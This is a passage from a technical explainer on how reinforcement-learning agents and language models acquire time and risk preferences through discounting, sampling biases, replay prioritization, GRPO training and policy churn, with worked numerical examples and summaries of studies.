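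An agent that ignores its future change of mind goes right, expecting 9. At step 2, its weights for steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1, so the immediate reward is worth 9 and waiting is worth 3 + 3 = 6. It takes the immediate reward and ends up with 5 by its original weights. An agent that plans around this later choice goes down instead and gets 8.

Such an agent may also benefit from giving up some reward now to restrict its later options. In the opening example, the hyperbolic agent values the 100 at 7.1 when it is 13 days away and the 50 at 4.5 when it is 10 days away. If the agent expects to give in and take the 50, it should be willing to give up as much as 2.6 now to remove that option.

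The remedy requires the agent to know exactly how its discounting will change at every future step. It may also leave several stable plans. In the example of the agent that always waits, going up at every odd step is stable. At an odd step, the agent knows that if it waits now, it will also wait at the next step, which puts the reward beyond its two-step horizon. Going up at every even step is stable for the same reason, but the agent collects 2/3 instead of 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one stable plan exists under their assumptions. They see the lack of a unique plan as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

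The theorem covers only weights that depend on time alone. Fedus and colleagues cite Pitis (2019), who set out conditions for rational choice over sequences of decisions and derived a discount that can differ by state and action. They want such a discount because risk depends on behaviour. An agent that heads for dangerous places is less likely to survive to collect later rewards.

Suppose each step on a path has a discount factor of 0.99 and each step on thin ice has one of 0.8. A reward of 100 is then worth about 97 if it comes after three path steps and about 51 if it comes after three ice steps. The agent treats equal delays differently, but its choices do not reverse as time passes. The steps already taken multiply the value of every remaining plan by the same factor, so the plan that was best at the start stays best. An observer who assumes a single discount factor could wrongly conclude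 that the agent's preferences are inconsistent.

### How an agent comes to discount hyperbolically

An agent can discount hyperbolically without containing a hyperbolic formula, because an average of exponential discounters gives the same result. If γ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight for a delay of t is

∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

Two discounters are enough to show why the average is not exponential. With γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the average weight falls by 30% over the first step, from 1 to 0.7. Between steps 10 and 11 it falls by only 10%, because by then nearly all of the average comes from the more patient discounter (γ = 0.9).

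Uncertainty about risk leads to the same average. Suppose an agent discounts a reward by the probability that it will survive to collect it. If the risk per step is constant and known, this probability is γᵗ. If the agent does not know the risk, it must average over the possible levels. Fedus and colleagues use Sozou's (1998) result that if the hazard rate (the risk of ending per unit of time) is exponentially distributed with mean k, the survival probability is exactly 1/(1 + kt). Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, also derive how the expected hazard rate changes as the agent survives. For this distribution, it falls from k at the start to k/(1 + kt) at time t, because long survival is evidence that the risk is low.

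Fedus and colleagues used this averaging to build a deep reinforcement-learning agent. Its neural network has one shared body and several sets of outputs, each of which learns Q-values for a different γ. Each set can use ordinary Q-learning, whose update formula assumes exponential discounting. A weighted sum of the Q-values from all the sets approximates the hyperbolic Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum.

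The first test of the method used Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. The agent trained without risk but with hyperbolic discounting. In the test, each episode had a hidden level of risk, or hazard rate, and rewards were not discounted. The agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single discount factor γ. An agent with γ = 0.975 still chose the best path but misjudged the value of the others. Much of the hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on the assumed distribution of risk. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution instead, its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the agent with γ = 0.975.

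The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, in 14 of 19 Atari video games. To find out why, Fedus and colleagues trained a second agent that had the same sets of outputs but chose its actions using only one γ, and it did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, and acting on hyperbolic values made no significant difference. This did not surprise the researchers, since Atari games contain little of the uncertain risk that favours hyperbolic discounting.

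### Why elapsed time matters

This agent's policy does not depend on how much time has passed. Schultheis and colleagues object that it therefore cannot reproduce the way hyperbolic preferences change over time. In the opening example, suppose the agent discounts because of an uncertain risk and has survived to day 10. It should now multiply the value of a reward by its chance of surviving until the reward arrives, given that it has already survived ten days. For the 100, three days away, this chance is (1/14)/(1/11), or about 79%. The 100 is therefore worth about 79, and the agent should keep to its plan and wait.

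An agent with a static policy discounts at every step as if it were day 0, so on day 10 it values the 100 at 25 and takes the 50. The agent with the time-dependent policy would also take the 50 if it got this offer on day 0. On day 10 it waits because surviving ten days is evidence that the risk is lower, so its two choices are consistent.

Schultheis and colleagues make value a function of both state and time. They solve the resulting equations with a neural network in two simulated problems, and also estimate discount functions from observed decisions. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, raise the same objection to Fedus and colleagues' agent and test a time-dependent version on Atari games. Their agent also combines Q-values for several discount factors, but the weights change with the number of steps t since the start of the episode:

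wᵢ(t) = wᵢγᵢᵗ / Σ wⱼγⱼᵗ

As t grows, the outputs with the highest γ receive nearly all the weight. Moghimi and colleagues call this agent time-consistent, meaning it keeps the objective it had at step zero. It also meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition, because at every step it weights the remaining dates in the same proportions as it did at the start.

They ran each agent three times on each of 50 games, with k = 0.05 and ten discount factors for the hyperbolic agents. The time-consistent agent did better than each alternative in most games:

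| Compared with | Does that agent see elapsed time? | Games in which the time-consistent agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static hyperbolic agent | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Static hyperbolic agent with a clock | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Several discount factors, acting on the largest | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Single discount factor, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

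The comparison with the agent that has a clock is the fairest because both agents receive the same information. The median improvement over that agent is less than half the improvement over the original static agent, which suggests that much of the larger gain came from seeing the time. If neither agent had a real advantage, a split as uneven as 33 to 17 would occur about 3% of the time. Neither exponential agent had a clock, so the results do not show that hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential discounting.

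The two hyperbolic agents also differ in patience. After 1,000 steps, the static agent still discounts the next step by about 5%, while the time-consistent agent discounts it by about 0.1%. Since the score adds up rewards from the whole game, the time-consistent agent's greater patience late in a game could explain part of its advantage, whether or not consistency itself matters. The scores also do not measure how often either agent abandoned a plan.

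Moghimi and colleagues studied choices more directly in a simulated investment problem. The agent starts with 100 units of wealth and can spend 100 on a goal halfway through or 150 on a goal at the end. When the later goal was worth twice as much and the problem lasted 30 periods, the hyperbolic agent reached the early goal in 44% of episodes, compared with 28% for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. The researchers interpret this as a sign of impatience and preference reversal.

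The result is clear evidence only of impatience. With k = 0.05, a reward at period 30 has 70% of the weight of one at period 15. An exponential agent with γ of about 0.976 would give the two dates the same relative weight, but it would never reverse a choice when both delays grow by the same amount. To demonstrate a reversal, the researchers would have to offer the same two goals at different distances and show that the agent's choice changes.

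### Deadlines the agent cannot see

Elapsed time can also matter because training episodes often end after a fixed number of steps, such as the 200 steps in Brown and Young's mazes. Suppose that a fork leads to a reward of 1 three steps away or a reward of 2 eight steps away, that either reward ends the episode, and that the agent doesn't discount. The agent should go for the 2 when 20 steps remain, but take the 1 when five remain, because it can no longer reach the 2. An agent that sees a clock can learn to do both, but its choices will seem to switch at random to an observer who doesn't record the time.

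If the agent cannot see a clock or count its steps, it cannot distinguish the two situations and must treat them alike. Suppose that during training it reaches the fork with 20 steps left in 60% of episodes and with five steps left in the rest. Going for the 2 yields an average reward of 1.2, which is more than 1, so the agent learns to go for the 2 every time, even when it has too few steps left to reach it. If it has 20 steps left in only 40% of episodes, the average is 0.8 and it learns to take the 1. Two agents can therefore learn opposite preferences from the same rewards because one of them more often reached the fork late in the episode.

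This effect differs from hyperbolic discounting. If the risk is constant but its size is uncertain, the agent should become more patient the longer it survives, whereas with a fixed deadline it should stop pursuing distant rewards as the end approaches. An agent that values rewards equally up to a fixed final step is time-consistent, but it has to know when that step is, as Lattimore and Hutter point out. An agent does not need to track time if episodes end at random with the same probability at every step, because that is equivalent to exponential discounting.

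### Time preference in language models

Researchers can estimate a discount function from a language model's stated preferences about money, even though no one chose that function. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices such as $31 today or $85 in seven days, to estimate the model's hyperbolic discount rate, k, per day.

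The estimate of k was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, and 0.0016 for the 8-billion-parameter version, a Gemini model and a Claude model. An earlier human study found 0.013 for a control group and 0.025 for heroin patients. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days, which is 77 days for the control group, 400 for Qwen3-4B and 625 for the other models. By this measure, the models were five to eight times as patient as the control group.

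Using a different method, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, and searched for the point at which the model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B had a switching point in 26 of the 27 questions. The median k implied by these points is 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire estimate and higher than the human control group's. The highest k for a single question was 0.657. A hyperbolic curve would give the same k for every question, so no single hyperbolic curve describes these choices.

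Rios-Sialer and colleagues also point out that a one-dollar change near a switching point could reverse a model's choice. Any agent with a sharp threshold will switch at some exact amount, so this alone is not a sign of incoherence. The thresholds' inconsistency with one another is stronger evidence.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first had opposite effects in the two sizes. Qwen3-4B became less responsive to the later sum, and the number of questions with a switching point fell from 26 to 10. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, writing that the money would be useful for immediate needs. In Qwen3-8B, that number rose from 8 to 12. The average k across those questions barely changed (0.084 to 0.086), so the larger model became somewhat more responsive to the amounts but not clearly more patient.

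The larger model was unusually patient when the researchers prompted it to answer as a heroin patient and write out its reasoning. It chose the later sum in 22 of the 27 original questions, often with the explanation that waiting would support recovery. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 that it could have had at once. Real heroin patients, by contrast, discounted delayed rewards more steeply than the control group.

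The written reasons did not always match the answers. Qwen3-4B, in the same role, wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". The reasons are therefore unreliable evidence of why a model chose one date over another. The questionnaire also cannot detect the reversal in the opening example, because one of the sums is always available today. Testing for that reversal would require repeating the question with both sums delayed by the same amount.

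### An option that cannot pay out in time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a stated deadline into account. They gave 30 models or model versions 960 prompts each. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave no deadline, and others gave one between one month and 50 years. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month option can pay out in time, so a model that takes the deadline into account should always choose it.

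Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the 4-billion-parameter model that always answers without a separate reasoning stage, chose the ten-year option 47%, 50% and 53% of the time at those three deadlines. These figures mostly reflect the order of the options. The model usually picked whichever option came first, so when the researchers swapped the order, it kept its choice in only 6%, 0% and 6% of pairs. The size of the later sum and the labels on the options made almost no difference.

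The model was less sensitive to order on other prompts. When the prompt gave no deadline, it chose the ten-year option 96% of the time and kept its choice in 92% of swapped pairs. It also chose correctly in either order when the deadline exactly matched one option's payout date. Its internal activations differed between short and long deadlines, so the model probably registered the deadline but used it incorrectly.

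Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the six-month option in 95–100% of prompts with deadlines of one to five years. Most open-weight models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer did so less than half the time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models passed by using a simple cutoff: they chose the short-term option for every deadline under ten years and the long-term option at ten years. But an agent that reasoned correctly about payout dates would also switch at ten years, when the larger sum arrives, so the switch alone cannot distinguish a shortcut from sound reasoning. The smaller Claude models provide better evidence of a shortcut because they began to choose by position at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, although Claude Opus 4.7 did not. Moving the larger payout to, say, seven years would separate the two explanations.

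The test does not show what reward training contributed to any of these results. The closest comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-4B. The original version, run without written reasoning, chose the ten-year option in 55%, 82% and 92% of prompts at deadlines of one, two and five years, so it was wrong more often than the 2507 version. However, its choices depended less on position at the two longer deadlines. The two versions differ in all of their post-training, so reinforcement learning is only one possible cause. The models that passed also differ from those that failed in size, data and training method. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would need to put the same questions to one model immediately before and after its reinforcement learning.

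## How sparse and noisy rewards bias choice

Two agents can end up with opposite preferences even when they train on the same rewards and receive them without delay, because each agent learns only about the options it tries. Suppose an option's first few payoffs happen to be lower than usual. The agent's estimate is now too low, so it chooses other options, gets no new evidence, and keeps the low estimate. If the first payoffs are higher than usual, the agent keeps choosing the option, and later payoffs correct the overestimate.

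Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too. They argued that people and organisations may look averse to risk or change simply because they repeat what has worked. Learning this way creates a bias against risky and new options, since these may look worse at first than they are.

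### Same training, opposite preferences

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure payoff of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent is greedy, meaning it always picks the option with the higher average payoff so far, and it already knows what the sure option pays. It starts with the gamble and switches to the sure option as soon as losses outnumber wins, because the gamble's average is then below 0.5.

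The number of wins minus losses is a random walk that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each try. A fair walk like this is certain to reach −1 eventually. Half of agents reach −1 and leave after the first try, 75% have left by the tenth, and 92% by the hundredth. They never come back, because their average for the gamble cannot change while they avoid it.

Rare payoffs make the errors larger. Suppose one option pays 10 with probability 0.1, for an average of 1, and the other always pays 0.8. After five tries of the first option, 59% of agents (0.9⁵) have seen no payoff and value it at zero, even though it is the better option. Another 33% have seen one payoff and value it at 2, and the rest value it at 4 or more. These estimates average 1 across agents, but each agent's estimate is off by at least 1.

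If the agents now choose greedily, the 59% take the sure option permanently. The others continue with the risky option, but some give up later. An agent with one payoff in its first five tries switches to the sure option after the thirteenth try if the next eight pay nothing, because its average payoff is then 10/13, which is less than 0.8. This happens to 43% of such agents. An agent would need 29 tries to bring the chance of seeing no payoff below 5%.

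Two agents with the same code and reward function can finish training with opposite preferences. Each may choose very consistently, so testing either one alone for coherence would reveal no problem. Researchers can see the difference only by training several agents and comparing them.

### When disappointment only reduces sampling

Most agents explore, so they return to a disappointing option now and then. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains as long as disappointment leads to fewer tries. In the paper's example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative.

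An initial average of +1 shrinks to an expected 2/12, or 0.17, because the ten new payoffs dilute it. An initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Since both starts are equally likely, the final average is too low, with a mean of −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero. This bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs.

Denrell proves that if a higher first average always leads a learner to take more samples, the learner's averages will be too low for any payoff distribution. The same is true of a learner that starts with a correct estimate and updates it at a fixed learning rate, as many Q-learning agents do. A learner that took more samples after a disappointment would have averages that are too high.

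Even Bayesian learners, which take the size of each sample into account, do not fully avoid this bias. Their beliefs are correct on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, more than half end up with a belief below the prior mean, balanced by a minority with higher beliefs.

The bias in an average disappears as samples accumulate, but a greedy agent can still prefer the safe option because it picks whichever option has the higher estimate, however small the difference.

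### Risk aversion that nobody programmed

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that an agent using the ε-greedy rule can come to prefer a certain reward to a risky one with the same average. Their agent can pull lever A, which always pays 0, or lever B, which pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. It keeps an average of the rewards from each lever, and the probability that it pulls lever A approaches 1 over time. This happens even though its objective doesn't include variance, which Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013) add in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* to make agents avoid risk.

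The agent favours lever B whenever the sum of B's payoffs so far is positive. With ε = 0.1, it pulls B in 95% of rounds when the sum is positive and 5% when it is negative. The sum therefore changes faster when it is above zero than when it is below.

A random walk's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of moves. The sum of B's payoffs is typically √(0.95/0.05), or 4.4, times as far from zero when it is positive as when it is negative. But B's payoffs average zero, so the sum must also average zero, and it must therefore be negative 4.4 times as often as it is positive. In the long run, B has the higher average 19% of the time, and the agent pulls A in about 78% of rounds. As ε shrinks, A's share approaches 100%.

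The theorem requires the exploration rate to fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, as with ε = 1/t in round t. One action must give a fixed payoff, and no other action may have a higher average payoff. The other actions' payoffs must have symmetric, continuous distributions, although the result also holds for payoffs of ±1.

The bias also appeared in simulations that relaxed these conditions. Agents still preferred the sure action when the risky payoffs were asymmetric. When every action was risky, they favoured the one with the lowest variance but did not always choose it.

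Avoiding risk doesn't reduce the average reward when the actions are equally good, but it does when the risky action is better. In one simulation, agents chose between a sure 0 and a reward drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.2, which averages 0.1. They showed a large bias towards the sure action for a long time, even though ε-greedy agents are certain to favour the better action eventually.

Haupt and Narayanan prove that two changes to the estimates remove the bias. One is to divide each payoff by the square root of the agent's probability of choosing that action. With ε = 0.1, this multiplies a payoff from lever B by 4.5 when the agent pulls B in 5% of rounds, but by only 1.03 when it pulls B in 95%. The sum now varies equally fast on both sides of zero, so the agent ends up pulling each lever half the time.

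This proof covers two actions whose payoffs both average zero, one of them fixed, and it requires exploration to fall more slowly than 1/√t. When the researchers simulated a third action, the correction no longer worked. They also tried dividing by the probability itself, which removes the bias from the estimates, but the agent then preferred the risky action.

The other correction adds a bonus to each action's average:

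ρ √(log t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the agent has taken the action, and ρ is a constant. With ρ = 2, after 1,000 rounds the bonus is 1.66 for an action with 10 tries and 0.17 for one with 990. The agent therefore goes back to actions it has rarely tried. If ρ is large enough, it takes all the actions that share the highest average payoff equally often, however many there are.

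Denrell and March point out that giving options a second chance protects a learner from rejecting good ones too early, but also makes it persist longer with bad ones.

### Cycles from a short memory

An agent that relies on its latest payoffs can also violate transitivity. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (Perepelitsa, 2019) studies a learner that gives each option a permanent score equal to its average payoff. The learner adds the latest payoff to the score of the option it just chose, then chooses again using the softmax rule.

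For example, suppose the temperature is 1 and there are three options. X always pays 1. Y pays 10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0. Z pays 40 with probability 0.2 and −5 otherwise, for an average of 4. The agent chooses repeatedly between two of them:

| Pair | Chance of switching away after choosing each option | Option chosen more often |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X 12%, Y 50% | X (81%) |
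| Y and Z | Y 50%, Z 58% | Y (54%) |
| Z and X | Z 70%, X 88% | Z (56%) |

When the agent chooses between Y and Z, a reward of −5 from Z leaves Z with a score of −1, compared with 0 for Y. The agent then switches to Y 73% of the time. Z gives −5 on 80% of tries, so the overall chance of switching away from Z is 58%. The overall chance of switching away from Y is 50%, because the agent almost always switches after a loss and almost never after a win. It therefore spends slightly more time on Y, although Z's average reward is 4 higher.

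The agent therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which forms a cycle. Z's high average often draws the agent away from X but has almost no effect on how long the agent stays with Y, because Y's payoffs are large enough to outweigh Z's average.

Perepelitsa proves that such cycles exist but does not test the model on people or trained agents. The effect fades as memory gets longer, because an average over many payoffs barely changes from one choice to the next. The scores then become fixed, and a softmax agent with fixed scores is transitive. Q-learning with a learning rate close to 1 may have a similar weakness, since its estimates depend almost entirely on the latest experience.

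### Replaying surprising experiences

Many deep reinforcement-learning agents store their recent steps in a replay memory and learn from random samples of it. When rewards are sparse, most of these samples are failures. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed replaying surprising steps more often. They measured surprise by the absolute size of the prediction error δ, so the chance of replaying step i is

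P(i) = |δᵢ|ᵃ / Σ |δₖ|ᵃ

The exponent a controls how strongly surprise affects which steps are replayed, and a = 0 gives uniform replay. Prioritised replay adds a small constant to each |δ| so that every step keeps some chance of selection. An agent with prioritised replay outscored the same agent with uniform replay in 41 of 49 Atari games.

This method can overvalue options with striking outcomes. Suppose an option gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 0.5, less than a sure 0.8. The memory holds 19 zeros for every reward of 10. Under uniform replay, the estimate Q settles at 0.5, where the upward pull from the reward (10 − Q) equals the downward pull from the zeros (19Q).

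With a = 1, the agent replays each step in proportion to its error, so larger errors lead to both more frequent and larger updates. The estimate settles where (10 − Q)² = 19Q², which gives Q = 1.9, and the agent prefers the worse option. This is salience in learning, because the large payoff gets a larger share of the updates than of the experience. The bias is the opposite of the hot stove effect, which makes agents undervalue options with rare payoffs.

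To correct it, Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by a weight:

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))ᵇ

Here N is the number of steps in memory. With b = 1, the weights exactly cancel the extra replays, and the estimate returns to 0.5. The researchers raise b to 1 only at the end of training, because they expect a small bias to matter little while the policy is still changing. Their best settings for this version on Atari started at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. In this example, those settings would give an estimate of about 1.0, so an agent tested early in training would still favour the worse option.

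Schaul and colleagues also kept rewards and errors in the Atari games between −1 and 1, so no single payoff could stand out as much as the 10 in the example. They acknowledge that prediction error can be a poor guide to what is worth learning when rewards are noisy. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts prioritized replay to language models.

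### Early commitment in policy-gradient agents

Policy-gradient agents can settle on a worse action even when the rewards contain no noise. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues trained agents to choose between two levers, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. A reward reinforced an action if it exceeded a baseline, which they set to −1. A reward of 0 exceeded this baseline, so pulling the worse lever made the agent more likely to pull it again.

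In one experiment, 100 agents ran for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share that ended up on the worse lever rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. All the agents had the same starting policy and rewards, so those with the same step size differed only in which levers they happened to pull early on.

Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. They proved that an agent trained with the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, may pull the worse lever forever. Ordinary policy-gradient agents eventually reach the better lever, but in the experiments they could stay stuck on the worse one for a long time.

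With two levers, any baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem, because the worse lever's reward falls below the baseline. With three levers that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, a baseline below 0.7 still reinforces the second-best lever. Many earlier studies had looked for baselines that reduce the variance of the updates, but some agents settled on the 0.7 lever even with the lowest-variance baseline. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes the best lever more probable after every pull, whichever lever the agent chooses.

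The researchers found the same pattern in a grid of four rooms. Goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 were in the two rooms next to the start, and a goal worth 1 was in the furthest room. Agents with lower baselines stopped varying their actions sooner and tended to collect less reward. Agents with the lowest baseline never reached a goal within the time limit.

The underlying problem is that the policy also determines which actions the agent learns about. Chung and colleagues prove that an agent choosing among levers will find the best one with any bounded baseline if it samples every lever often enough and reweights its updates to compensate. The minimum sampling rate may fall over time, but must fall more slowly than 1/√t, the same limit as in Haupt and Narayanan's reweighting method.

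### Pass/fail rewards in language models

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards often gives a language model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies then earn the maximum reward, because a policy can divide its probability among the correct answers in any way. The reward therefore does not determine which correct answer the model should prefer.

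When two answers earn the same reward, training can strengthen the model's existing preference for one of them. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers 60% of the time, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. It samples A three times as often as B, so A gets three times as many upward updates. For a softmax policy, the average policy-gradient update raises A's score by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 1, A goes from being 3 times as probable as B to 3.4 times, and the ratio continues to grow with further updates.

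*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a small simulation with three correct outputs. The simulation trains a policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Nearly all the probability ended up on the correct output that the policy had preferred at the start.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dymetman shows that as this penalty approaches zero, the ideal policy is the original model restricted to its correct answers. In the example above, that policy would give A 75% of the time and B 25%, so the original preference would stay the same size. But a network usually cannot represent this policy exactly, and weakening the penalty then pushes the model towards a small number of correct answers.

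In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) tested whether GRPO favours likely answers in a real model. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a language model that writes mathematical proofs, on about 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted it. For the first 800 theorems, the researchers ranked each theorem's proofs by their probability under the original model. Training was more likely to raise the probability of correct proofs that had ranked high, and almost never raised the probability of the lowest-ranked correct proofs.

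Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose training raises p from 50% to 90% on one theorem but lowers it from 1% to 0.1% on another. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%, while average pass@512 falls from over 99% to 70%. On 200 theorems that He and colleagues held back from training, GRPO similarly raised pass@N for N from 1 to 16 but lowered it below the original model's when N was large.

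However, with 32 attempts per theorem during training, the GRPO model solved 153 more theorems than the original model. Training went through the theorems only once, so the model had not practised on any of them beforehand.

He et al. also note that the GRPO formula itself does not favour likely answers. It stops reinforcing an answer once the answer's probability has risen by a set ratio, and a rare answer reaches that limit after only a small increase in probability. They suspect the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

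*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that low-probability tokens have a disproportionate influence on GRPO training. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. This finding is compatible with the one about unlikely proofs, although the two seem to conflict. An unlikely token is not the same as an unlikely proof, and a strong influence can lower a probability as well as raise it.

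He et al. tried two remedies. One reduces the reward for the most probable correct proofs to about three-quarters. The other makes several passes over each batch of proofs, so that after the likely proofs reach the limit, later passes reinforce the rarer ones.

| Training method | Theorems solved during training (of 9,600) |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two passes | 8,008 |
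| Three passes | 8,006 |
| Lower reward for likely proofs, one pass | 8,023 |
| Lower reward for likely proofs, two passes | 8,065 |

The modified versions also penalized moving away from the original model five times as strongly, but the researchers report that this change alone did not substantially improve pass@N. Lowering the reward for likely proofs improved pass@N at large N but slightly reduced pass@1 and pass@2. These results come from one model and one kind of task, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

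Neither remedy helps if the model never samples a correct answer. A model that proves a theorem on 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of failing all 32 attempts. The reward then gives GRPO no training signal, because every attempt scores the same. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that encourages exploration by adding a bonus to final answers, similar to Haupt and Narayanan's bonus for neglected actions.

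## Small value gaps and choices that flip during training

Even after an agent has reached a sparse reward so many times that unlucky early samples no longer matter, it can still flip between actions. Its value estimates always contain some error. The value gap is the difference between the action values of the best and second-best actions. When this gap is smaller than the error, even a small error can reverse the agent's choice.

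Suppose the only reward is a 1 at the end of a corridor, d steps away. A step towards it has an action value of γᵈ⁻¹. A step in the wrong direction costs two extra moves, one away and one back, so its value is γᵈ⁺¹. The difference is

value gap = γᵈ⁻¹ − γᵈ⁺¹ = γᵈ⁻¹(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99, the gap is about 0.019 at 5 steps, 0.0074 at 100 steps and 0.001 at 300 steps. If the network overestimates the wrong step by 0.005, it still values the right step 0.014 higher at 5 steps, but at 300 steps it values the wrong one 0.004 higher. If it also underestimates the right step by 0.005, the choice can flip at any distance of 70 steps or more.

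The gap is always 2% of the right step's value, so prediction errors would do less harm if they shrank along with the values. But Q-learning networks usually train on the squared prediction error, which penalises an error of 0.005 equally whether the true value is 0.96 or 0.05.

Changing the discount factor helps only a little. At 300 steps, the best γ is about 0.9967, which gives a gap of 0.0025. A penalty of 0.1 for every step before the goal, as in Brown and Young's mazes, makes each gap 11 times as large when γ is 0.99. The penalty also makes the range of values 11 times as large, so it helps only if the network's errors do not grow with that range.

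The loss is as small as 0.001 only if the agent turns round after its mistake. A greedy agent with fixed estimates repeats the mistake whenever it returns to the same square, so it moves back and forth between two squares, never collects the reward, and loses the full 0.05 that the position was worth. A random action or a further update to the network can break the loop.

### How often choices flip

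Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much an agent's policy changes from one update to the next. For a state s, they define the change between an old policy π and a new policy π′ as

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

The sum runs over the actions, and W is the total probability that moves between them. When the two close estimates in the earlier example drift and swap places, W is only 0.07 for the softmax policy but 1 for a greedy policy, which switches completely. Averaged over states, W for a greedy policy is the share of states in which the preferred action changed.

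Many deep Q-learning agents keep an older copy of their network to stabilise training. Schaul and colleagues compared the action each network valued most when the copy was exactly one update behind, using states from the agent's replay memory. They tested two agents on 15 Atari games, with three training runs per game. DoubleDQN has 1.7 million weights and learns from 32 steps at a time. R2D2 is larger, has a memory of earlier frames, and learns from 2,560 steps at a time.

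The greedy action changed in about 9% of states per update in DoubleDQN and about 6% in R2D2. DoubleDQN makes around ten million updates, so at that rate the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. The researchers call this policy churn, because most of the change may be unnecessary. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000 updates, but it takes roughly one.

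Churn continued after the agents had stopped improving. In Pong, where the final policy is arguably optimal, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update.

### What causes the flips

The researchers tested several explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some actions do the same thing | Give the agent extra copies of every action | Most switches were still between actions that are not equivalent |
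| The agent's changing behaviour changes its data | Continue training on data from a frozen policy | Churn stayed high |
| The learning targets keep moving | Train on observed returns instead of the network's own estimates | Churn stayed at a similar level |
| Value gaps are small | Use Advantage Learning, which lowers the values of worse actions | Churn fell substantially |
| Updates spread through a deep network | Freeze every layer except the last | Churn fell dramatically |

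Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn mainly requires both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state. Small value gaps then help determine where the resulting errors flip a choice. Churn can also happen without a network. For example, if two levers both give a reward of 1 and their estimates in a table start near zero, updating the estimates in turn can put the most recently updated lever ahead every time.

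The researchers found that neither how often a game gives a reward nor any of several other properties of the games clearly predicted churn in R2D2, although the corridor calculation might suggest more churn in games with rarer rewards. How much reward the agent loses by making a mistake may matter more than how often rewards arrive. In six levels of DM-Lab, a set of 3D environments, R2D2's greedy action changed in about 20% of states per update. The researchers suggest that this may be because the agent can easily undo most actions there at the next step, as in the corridor.

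### How value and policy changes feed each other

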